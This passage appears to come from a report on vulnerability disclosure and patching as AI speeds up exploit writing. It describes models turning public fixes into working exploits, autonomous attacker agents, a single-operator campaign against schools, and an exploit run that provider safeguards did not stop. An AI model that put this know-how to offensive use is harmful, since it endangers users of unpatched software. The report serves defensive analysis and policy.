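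However, Anthropic's version lets a maintainer gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate, because the company generally defers to maintainers on severity. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since maintainers often have good reasons to lower a rating, as curl's did for most of the findings from Anthropic's scanner.

Tying the deadline to repair capacity fits the evidence best for small projects, which are limited by staffing rather than willingness. For a rich vendor, it would bring back the problem of the CERT years, because a company that hired fewer engineers would get a longer deadline. A finder could limit the arrangement to unpaid maintainers and set the pace from the project's record of past fixes instead of the project's own estimate. The finder could also publish a hash for every waiting report, as Anthropic does, so that outsiders could see the queue growing without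 seeing the flaws in it.

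## Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

A disclosure deadline pushes a vendor to publish a fix, but the fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the new code with the old. Larkspur's fix, for example, adds a check on the length of a caption. An attacker who notices the new check can infer that earlier versions accept captions of any length, and everyone who has not updated is still running one of those versions. When the source code is secret, attackers compare the old and new program files instead, which is harder because the files contain machine instructions without the names and comments that help people read source code.

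Writing an exploit for a patched flaw used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

For most attackers, an n-day is a good substitute for a zero-day. Most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A zero-day works on every machine that runs the program, while an n-day works only on those without the update, but criminals seldom need every machine. If a million servers run a program and a tenth are still unpatched a month after the fix, a gang that can extort 50 companies a month has 100,000 servers to choose from. A zero-day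 would bring in little more money unless the richest victims are also the quickest to update.

An n-day is also much cheaper than a zero-day. Anthropic's model turned Windows patches into exploits for about $2,000 each in model charges, whereas Hacking Team paid $95,000 for a secret Windows exploit, though that price also covered exclusivity. Cheap n-days should reduce what criminals will pay for zero-days. N-days matter less to a spy agency that wants to read one particular phone, because only a zero-day will work if the owner installs updates promptly.

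### Three delays

The patch gap can contain three delays. During the first, the fix is visible but users cannot get it yet, because many open-source projects put a fix into their public source code and release it later with other changes. For 18 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine in early 2026, Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days, which they call fast by the industry's standards. For Larkspur, the wait was 12 days.

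The second delay comes from backporting, which means copying each fix into every version a project supports. Projects often support several versions at once because some customers can't easily move to the newest. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, looks for fixes that maintainers made in a project's main code but never copied into the version people use. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he puts his results "in the thousands".

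Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. But backporting is mostly manual, and small teams would rather spend their time on new features than on automating it. Some had created a label that was supposed to trigger backporting and then forgot to use it. Many of the changes mention a security advisory number, which helped Nisimi find the most serious cases and would help an attacker just as much. Some of the scan's candidates may be wrong, for example because the released version never contained the faulty code. But if even a few hundred are right, users of those versions are worse off than people waiting for a scheduled release, because nobody is preparing an update for them.

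The third delay is the time users take to install an available update. The last Larkspur user took 44 days. Under Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of a company's computers, which don't have to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues think most companies are slower.

### From a fix to a working exploit

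Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models reduce the time an attacker needs to turn a public fix into an exploit. They gave each model the fixes for the 18 Firefox flaws, one at a time, on a machine without internet access. Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of the flaws and built exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, so an attacker could have had it 18 days before Mozilla released the fix to users.

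They also tested 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them and gained complete control with eight, for $15,700 in model charges. The publicly available Opus 4.8 crashed it with 15 but never gained control. Keeping source code secret therefore still gave some protection against the models available to the public in June 2026.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers had already identified which changes were security fixes, and the exploits had to defeat only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. A study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, removed both advantages and used a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack in which just opening a web page would let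 the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 received a Firefox release, a few simple tools and whatever was public on release day. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model worked without help after a first instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Mozilla describes such fixes in its source code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. It then chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

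GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took 12 of the allowed 48 hours, and each version cost about $1,000. Because the result counts versions, it does not show how often individual attempts would succeed. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 per version. A criminal group would have to pay most of that only once. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, although the researchers described it to the model as a security exercise.

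Firefox now releases updates every week, which may not be fast enough. If fixes became public at random times and each shipped in the next weekly release, an attacker who needed 48 hours to build an exploit would have it ready before the release for 71 per cent of fixes. An attacker who needed 12 hours would have it ready for 93 per cent.

The Firefox result depended partly on luck, however, because the published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions and GLM-5.3 also needed a flaw that nobody had reported. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder. But KIberblick reports that the model had found it unaided in every attempt. Anyone else running GLM-5.3 on Firefox could well have found it too. This is unusually direct evidence that users of one model rediscover each other's zero-days.

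Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that a better model or better instructions would also fail.

A fix for one product can also reveal the same flaw in others. In June 2026 the security firm Calif published details of a flaw in how several web servers handle HTTP/2, a standard for loading web pages. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: HTTP/2 Bomb*, quotes Calif's explanation that it had used the public fixes for some servers to find the same flaw in Microsoft's server and two others. The flaw was a zero-day for users of those three servers.

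### Attackers who watch for fixes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. The library had a flaw that could let visitors read files outside a website's own folder. In August 2026, he and his colleagues shared a fix publicly for discussion. Willison (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that about ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that probed for the flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. Before this, he had thought a release within a week or two was reasonable.

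This striking timing comes from one website, and scanners try requests of this general kind all over the internet whether or not there has been a fix. Attackers can also watch for fixes without AI. In 2021, scanning for a similar flaw in the Apache web server began five days after the fix entered the public code and two days before the announcement, according to Duo's *Scanning activity for Apache flaw began before public disclosure*. If Madhavapeddy is right about the cause, the delay between fix and scanning has shrunk from five days to ten minutes. Users of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, also depended on Debian to adopt the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* listed every version of its cohttp package as vulnerable, although version 6.3.0 of the library itself no longer had the flaw.

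Better evidence that attackers automatically monitor for patches came in November, when Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found an attacker's system that exploited patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*).

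One person can reach hundreds of victims this way. In an earlier campaign, on 31 August, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that many schools use. The agents ran on a cheap downloadable model and wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days. They broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays this account from GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet-wide attacks.

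### Google's figures for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rates in this table are derived from further detail in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

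| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| Others, by subtraction | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Rated High Risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

If the totals include the zero-days, n-days (the other exploited flaws) account for a little over half of the increase. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google's researchers, who likewise attribute the growth mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for new flaws.

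Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to control computers from a distance. An AI agent built by the security firm Hacktron found the flaw, which let a stranger run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

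### Does disclosure arm attackers?

The BeyondTrust case suggests that it does. As far as the public record shows, nobody was attacking the flaw before Hacktron's discovery became public, and six groups were attacking it a week later. Attackers moved even faster on a flaw in the programming tool Marimo, using it less than ten hours after its disclosure, according to Digital Today.

Such cases get attention because they are fast, but broader records show less change. Among flaws added to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The median time from publication to public exploit code rose to five days in 2026, from one or two in earlier years. By Mandiant's count, the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days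 in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

The chance that attackers exploit any given flaw does not seem to have risen either. The 141 exploited flaws Google counted are 0.23 per cent of those disclosed in the period. Lbath and colleagues counted about 4,000 new records a month in 2025, and at that rate the 127 exploited flaws Google counted that year would be about 0.27 per cent of the total. The number of exploited flaws rose in 2026 roughly in proportion to the number disclosed. Defenders still have more exploited flaws to deal with, and attackers may have learned of some of them through disclosure.

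Disclosure cannot have started the attacks on most of the 141 exploited flaws, because about 88 of them (11 a month) were zero-days, which attackers were using before a patch existed. The other 53 or so were n-days, roughly one in 1,100 of the flaws disclosed. Disclosure may still have made attacks on the zero-days far more common, as Bilge and Dumitras found for earlier ones, but a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks. The print-server campaign, for example, had 395 victims but adds only two flaws to the count.

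VulnCheck found no clear rise. According to The Next Web, it counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Its 2025 count leaves out flaws first exploited after 31 days, yet still exceeds Google's total for that year. Google must therefore have missed many attacks or required stronger evidence of them, and part of its increase could come from better detection.

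This question is hard to answer mainly because there is no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found if defenders had kept quiet, or how many attacks the fixes prevented. A large vendor could learn something about the effect of publishing details by releasing every fix on schedule and choosing at random whether to publish the technical details the same day or 30 days later. If attacks started equally soon in both groups, then attackers were not using the published details.

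### Are most disclosed flaws harmless?

The figure of one exploited flaw in 431 is too low, so the rest can't be dismissed. Google Threat Intelligence Group says in its annual zero-day review that it may not see all exploitation and that its numbers change as past incidents come to light. Attackers also need time to exploit a flaw, and investigators need time to find the attacks, but about a third of the flaws disclosed from January to August had been public for two months or less. The same delay means that the rise since 2025 is probably larger than it looks, because investigators have had longer to find attacks on flaws from 2025.

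Even if Google sees only one exploited flaw in ten, attackers exploit just 2.3 per cent of flaws. The share also varies widely between flaws. Google rates about 97 per cent of flaws as Low or Medium Risk. If that holds for 2026, around 1,800 of the year's flaws were more serious, and attackers exploited at least 75 of them, or about 4 per cent. This would overstate the risk if Google's analysts raise a flaw's rating after seeing attacks on it.

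AI tends to find the more dangerous kinds of flaw. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google suggests that this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive software. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited one of 126 published flaws from Anthropic's ledger. At Google's average rate of exploitation, there would be a 25 per cent chance of seeing at least one such case, so it is still unclear whether attackers prefer flaws found by AI.

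Attackers may also have ignored a flaw only because writing an exploit used to take too much expert time. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those 14, and gained complete control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Such ratings reflect what human experts found worth their time. Past exploitation rates have the same weakness, so they are a reasonable guide to which flaws to patch first but a poor reason to leave one unpatched.

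### Quiet fixes or clear advisories

A project can try to hide a security fix by publishing it without explanation. Mozilla does this for Firefox, and its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) explains that the bug reports stay private until most users have updated. A project can instead publish a clear advisory, which tells users and attackers at the same time which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and what people can do until they update.

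Suppose 100 groups would attack a flaw if they knew about it, and users take 40 days on average to install an unexplained update but 20 days if an advisory urges them to. If only ten of the groups can recognise a quiet fix, the average user faces ten groups for 40 days, or 400 group-days of danger. An advisory would increase this to 2,000, because all 100 groups would know for 20 days. If AI lets 80 groups recognise the fix, staying quiet results in 3,200 group-days and the advisory becomes the better choice. In general, a quiet fix is safer only if

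share of attackers who recognise it unaided < installation time with an advisory / installation time without one

The Epoch study suggests that the left side is rising quickly, since a downloadable model recognised Mozilla's disguised fixes. Administrators and Linux distributions, which need to act on a quiet fix, are now the most likely to miss it. Even projects that want to disclose fixes clearly may do so late. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, says GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks. He releases fixes with the number marked as pending, so an administrator who searches for the number won't find it.

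Publishing a vague warning before the fix is ready can be the worst choice, because it might give attackers enough information to find the flaw while users have no fix to install. Madhavapeddy, quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), found that his own AI agents could locate the cohttp flaw "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*".

Ament and colleagues advise projects to keep fixes private until they can release them, and not to publish several at once if an attacker could chain the flaws they fix. This would remove the first delay, but fewer people could review and test each fix, and the project would have to keep an embargo while others may be finding the same flaw. Once the update is out, the right amount of detail depends on who installs it. Firefox mostly updates itself, so an advisory does little to speed installation, and Mozilla can withhold the details for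 a few weeks with little downside. With a remote-access server like BeyondTrust's, an administrator may have to interrupt people's work to install the update, and needs to know why it's urgent.

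## How fast flaws can be fixed and fixes installed

Telling administrators that an update is urgent helps only if the update exists and they have time to install it. In 2026, many open-source projects could not fix flaws as fast as AI systems reported them, and many organisations were slow to install the fixes they received.

A reported flaw passes through a chain of queues. Somebody has to check the report, write a fix, review it, release it, record the flaw in a public catalogue and install the update. Suppose 20 valid reports reach Larkspur's maintainers each week, and they have time to check 30, write fixes for 12, review 8 and release 15. They finish only 8 a week, because review is the slowest step, so the backlog grows by 12 a week and reaches 624 after a year. A flaw that joins the end of the queue then has to wait

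wait ≈ backlog / flaws finished per week = 624 / 8 = 78 weeks

A model that wrote every fix instantly would not shorten this wait, because the extra fixes would still have to be reviewed. Handling severe flaws first gets those fixed sooner. If two of the 20 weekly reports are severe, the maintainers can fix both within days, but that leaves six review slots for the other 18.

### Anthropic's disclosure record

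Anthropic publishes a count for most of these stages. The table compares the counts for 22 May 2026, from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, with those on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November, 164 days later.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
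| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 | 23 |

By November, about 28,400 candidate flaws had gone neither to an outside firm for checking nor straight to a maintainer, up from 20,000 in May. Another 4,147 had passed the outside check but had not reached a maintainer. Some of those are duplicates or flaws that the project is unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many real ones.

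The third queue is at the projects, which had 4,458 reports without a known patch, a number that grew by 126 a week. At 23 patches a week, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the queue even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The share of reports they had acknowledged also fell, from 91 per cent in May to 71 per cent by November.

Anthropic said in May that a severe bug takes two weeks on average to patch. That can be consistent with the four-year figure, because an average of this kind normally covers only the flaws that somebody has fixed. If maintainers fix ten flaws in two weeks each and never fix the other ninety, the average is two weeks. Maintainers probably also fix the severe flaws first. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

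The four-year estimate has several weaknesses. No outside firm had checked 3,225 of the reports, and maintainers will never patch the ones that are wrong. According to Lbath and colleagues, projects had fixed 5 per cent of the unreviewed reports and 25 per cent of the reviewed ones, though their split of the 5,087 reports differs slightly from the dashboard's. Reports that may not deserve a fix therefore explain part of the low overall rate, but three-quarters of the reviewed reports had no known fix either.

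The patch rate also looks low because there has been little time to fix recently reported flaws, but the May figures show that this is only part of the reason. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 per cent of those reports more than five months after that date.

Some fixes also go unrecorded, because maintainers can repair flaws without publishing advisories, and Anthropic then has to find the fixes by scanning the code. If it misses half of them, the true rate is about 45 a week and the wait is 19 months. The two sets of totals are not quite comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November counts, so reports probably grew more than the table shows. A known patch is also only a fix in the project's code, and many users may not have installed it.

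In June, Schneier (2026) called the shortage of patches "weird" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details that would explain it. The ledger of findings has since made some of those details public. Figures collected by Lbath and colleagues show that older programmes also had low patch rates when they sent reports in bulk.

| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Fixed |
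|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux, 2019 to 2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
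| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Reports from syzbot, most of which predate AI discovery, fared no better than Anthropic's reviewed ones. The programmes' reports differ in age and severity, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a project would understandably treat 87 well-chosen reports differently from several thousand.

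Companies that search their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can assign its own staff to fix its code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Flaws that get fixed are not taking much longer to fix than before. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median, 148 days, is the highest in the quarterly series, but it is based on only 28 cases. Chrome's median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. These medians leave out unfixed flaws, so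 they would look stable even if a growing share of reports never got a fix.

### The load further down the chain

By 13 November, the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to a count by The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite. Administrators need to know which of their machines each flaw affects. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the flaws' CVE records. Its staff fell far behind in 2024, and in 2026 they limited full analysis to the records they consider most important. Scanning tools that depend on the product lists may miss the other flaws.

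Large vendors are releasing many more fixes than they did a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update. In October it fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 in October 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 for November. Microsoft packages most of its fixes into monthly updates, so administrators don't have to install each one separately, but they have to test a package that changes far more of the system at once.

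TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel went from about 500 CVE records per release to more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Kernel maintainers used to receive two or three security reports a week and now receive five to ten a day. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". The CVE count exaggerates the danger, because most of the flaws are minor or in obsolete code, and the kernel project gives CVE numbers to almost any bug that could affect a running system. But companies whose rules require them to assess every CVE record still have to do that work.

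Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, responded by moving to a two-week cycle for kernel updates. If a safe workaround exists, Canonical aims to offer it within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure, for use until a patch is ready, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). A faster cycle shortens the wait for a release but gives administrators more work, since they may have to restart their servers 26 times a year to stay current.

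Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found, according to a CNBC report cited by Hendrix and Faler. At $100 an hour, a full year of their work would cost about $200 million. Few organisations can afford to hire on that scale. Verizon found that in 2025, organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, which are the most urgent to address.

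The load may not keep growing, since Torvalds saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted patches to his own project had peaked. But Lbath and colleagues found that the total number of new CVE records was still rising in October.

### What caused the November outages?

In the week beginning 12 November 2026, failures interrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States. Many people blamed hurried patching, but the affected organisations' explanations only partly support this.

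| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Communications, which halted flights nationwide | Work to replace copper cable with fibre, which flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online banking | A "software bug" |
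| Apple, the same week | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |

A classified network at the National Security Agency also went down. Stanciuc reports that three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the agency had privately blamed the failures on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws. That account is second-hand, and the banks and the agency had reason to prefer that explanation to poor engineering. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly attributed the failures to "maintenance and technical changes" and described them as separate.

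If the official account is right, the aviation failure had little to do with patching, because engineers were replacing cables. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the company's outage to a defect specific to the configuration that its email service used. Servers stopped responding when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same machines and North American use was at its peak. Ticong's *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (2026) adds that the defect was months old and that recovery measures also failed. An emergency patch in November therefore did not create the defect, but the maintenance that helped expose it could have included security updates.

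Chase's and Apple's explanations are compatible with a faulty patch, but neither company mentioned security in them. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything.

Rushed patching could plausibly cause outages. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Former officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026). Old systems add to the risk because they are hard to upgrade (Geller, *‘What the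 hell is going on?’*, 2026).

Outages can increase even if companies test each change as carefully as before. If one change in a thousand causes a serious failure, a company that goes from 200 changes a month to 1,600 should expect eight failures every five months instead of one. To find out whether patches caused the increase, investigators would need each organisation's record of changes, including which ones were security fixes, how much testing it skipped and how often similar changes had failed in earlier years.

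### When waiting to install is rational

Installing a patch immediately risks a defect that nobody has noticed yet, but waiting leaves the machine open to attack. Beattie and colleagues modelled this choice in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). The risk from a bad patch falls over time as early users discover its defects, while the risk of a break-in grows. The best time to install is when the expected cost of patching drops below the expected cost of not patching. From their records of patches and recalls, they concluded that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install.

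A simplified version shows how AI changes the answer. Let f be the chance that a patch is faulty, F the damage if it is, and T the average number of days before other users expose the fault. Let a be the daily chance of an attack and B the damage from a break-in. Then

expected cost of waiting t days = f × F × e^(−t/T) + a × B × t

The first term is the remaining risk from the patch, and the second is the risk from attackers. The cost is lowest at

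t = T × ln( f × F / (T × a × B) )

or at zero if this is negative. Suppose a patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 million outage, others expose its faults in ten days on average, and being unpatched costs an expected $1,000 a day.

| Situation | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 16 days |
| Attacks five times as likely | Install at once |
| Patches twice as likely to be faulty | 23 days |
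| Both changes | 7 days |

Customers have reason to install patches sooner when attackers exploit flaws faster, but they also have reason to wait if the patches were rushed. If a vendor skips testing to release a fix a few days earlier, sensible customers will wait longer before installing it, and that delay can exceed the days saved.

How long to wait before installing a fix also depends on the flaw. Attackers never use most flaws, so waiting a few weeks to fix an obscure one on an internal machine adds little risk. Waiting is much riskier for a remote-access server that anyone on the internet can reach. A workaround like Canonical's lowers the chance of attack in the meantime, which makes a longer wait safer.

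Waiting to install a patch helps only if other people install it sooner and discover its faults. If every administrator waited 16 days, they would all face the faults on day 17. An organisation can avoid depending on others by installing a patch on a few of its own machines first and the rest a day or two later. Automatic updates shorten the wait for people who would otherwise forget. In studies that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

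### Can AI supply the missing capacity?

AI systems can already write many fixes. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched for flaws in open-source programs and repaired them without human help. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

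These results are good evidence that machines can write fixes cheaply, but planted flaws may be easier to repair than real ones. A patch that passes the tests may also be wrong. It may block the input that demonstrated the flaw but not other inputs that trigger it, or it may break a feature that the tests don't cover.

Maintainers' decisions on whether to accept patches are a stronger test, and Lbath and colleagues collect several examples. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers merged 69 per cent of the patches from Patch the Planet, whose submissions had human review. Linux kernel maintainers accepted every backport submitted by an agent called PortGPT, although copying an existing fix to an older version is easier than designing a new one.

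OpenAI reports that users rolled back only 0.53 per cent of the fixes from Defense Factory, its repair service for selected partners. But users roll back a fix only when they notice a problem, so a patch that left the flaw open without anyone noticing would count as a success. In one benchmark, a language model working alone also introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing old ones.

The main obstacle to fixing flaws is a shortage of people who know a program well enough to approve a change to it, or to redo a poor one, as curl's maintainers often had to. Access to a good model is less of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, fixed 80 per cent of a set of real flaws, compared with 81 to 84 per cent for two OpenAI models.

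Suppose the same few people do all the work on Larkspur, and each flaw takes two hours to check, four to fix, three to review and one to release. If a model writes perfect fixes at no cost, the time per flaw falls from ten hours to six. The maintainers then finish 13 flaws a week instead of 8, but 20 still arrive. Pesoli and colleagues treat an accepted fix as costing more than a finding because it also includes preparing, reviewing and releasing the patch. Eight hours of that work at $100 an hour would cost $800, roughly their upper estimate for producing each OpenBSD finding.

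To keep up, Larkspur would have to let AI check patches as well. On one benchmark, a language model agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85 per cent of the time. If it makes mistakes equally often on good and bad patches, and 200 of 1,000 patches are bad, it would approve 680 good patches and 30 bad ones. About 4 per cent of the approved patches would then be faulty, which is much better than 20 per cent and might be good enough for a first filter, but is too high for automatic installation in a bank. The model would also reject 120 good patches, which somebody would have to recover or rewrite.

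AI is therefore most likely to relieve the shortage where one organisation owns the code, has thorough tests and can quickly undo a mistake. Volunteer projects often lack all of these. Better tests would help them accept AI-written fixes safely. Models can help write the tests, but a maintainer has to decide what the program should do.

### More capacity or fewer flaws

Paying maintainers addresses the shortage most directly. Anthropic reports 149 flaws a week to open-source projects, and clearing its backlog in a year would take another 86 fixes a week. If each fix took eight hours, the work would take 47 full-time people and cost about $10 million a year at $100 an hour. That is a twentieth of the estimate above for Bank of America's contractors, and every user of the software would benefit. But no single user has a reason to pay for everyone else, which helps explain why the work goes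 undone.

Money can't add this capacity immediately, because the reports cover 680 projects and a newcomer needs time to learn each one and earn its maintainers' trust. Hiring existing maintainers avoids that delay, but some have other careers and may not want the job. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation initiative that helps maintainers process reports. Nobody has yet measured how many more fixes such funding produces. Even so, Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for review, patches and backports before paying to find more flaws, which makes sense when thousands of confirmed flaws are already waiting.

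Sending a fix with each report takes the finder little effort and helps projects where writing the fix is the slowest step. It helps Larkspur less, because review is already the slowest step there, and a bad patch can waste more of the reviewers' time than it saves. Finders could reduce that risk by including a test that fails on the old code and passes on the patched code.

Ranking flaws by the likelihood of attack helps administrators use their existing patching capacity better, though it doesn't add any. Reuters reports that, by VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's first 100,000 published flaws. An administrator who knew which ones in advance could ignore almost 99 per cent of the list. Suppose a real ranking put 80 per cent of the exploited flaws in its top tenth. Patching that tenth first would fix about 1,090 of them for a tenth of the work, but leave about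 270 in the rest of the list, which administrators reach last.

Severity ratings are becoming less useful for deciding which fixes to install first, because more than half of new records are now rated high or critical. The share rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. Records of past attacks are a better guide, though cheaper exploits may make them less reliable too. Administrators can at least consider whether a stranger can reach the vulnerable program from the internet, since they have better information about this than any central catalogue provides.

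Removing whole classes of flaw shortens every later queue, because fewer flaws arrive. Lbath and colleagues compared 15 defences and rated the evidence as strong for only one, the use of programming languages that prevent memory errors. This defence works best for new code, as the Android figures showed. Using AI to translate old code into such languages is still at an early stage, and most published attempts cover no more than a few thousand lines.

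Developers can also make unfixed flaws less useful to attackers. Chrome's Site Isolation feature puts different websites in separate processes. In the six months after its introduction, reports of one kind of bypass between sites fell from nine to two. Mathematical proofs can rule out certain failures. Claude produced proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash, but the proofs cover only inputs up to a set size.

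Deleting code is often the option that takes the least work. In experiments, researchers removed 50 to 85 per cent of the Linux code that an attacker could reach by leaving out features that a particular machine did not need. The kernel's maintainers did something similar for everyone in 2026 when they dropped a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, an obsolete type of digital phone line. TechSpot reports that this code contained dozens of recorded flaws. Nobody will have to write or review patches for it in new versions of Linux, but people who still use the old hardware will have to replace it or stay on an older version.

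## Government decisions to disclose or keep flaws

Governments deliberately keep some software flaws secret, which prevents vendors from fixing them. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a popular phone can use it to read a terrorist's messages, or it can tell the vendor, which protects everyone who carries that phone, including the country's own ministers. It can't do both for long. Some governments make this choice through an equities process, named after the competing interests, or "equities", of their departments.

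### The American process

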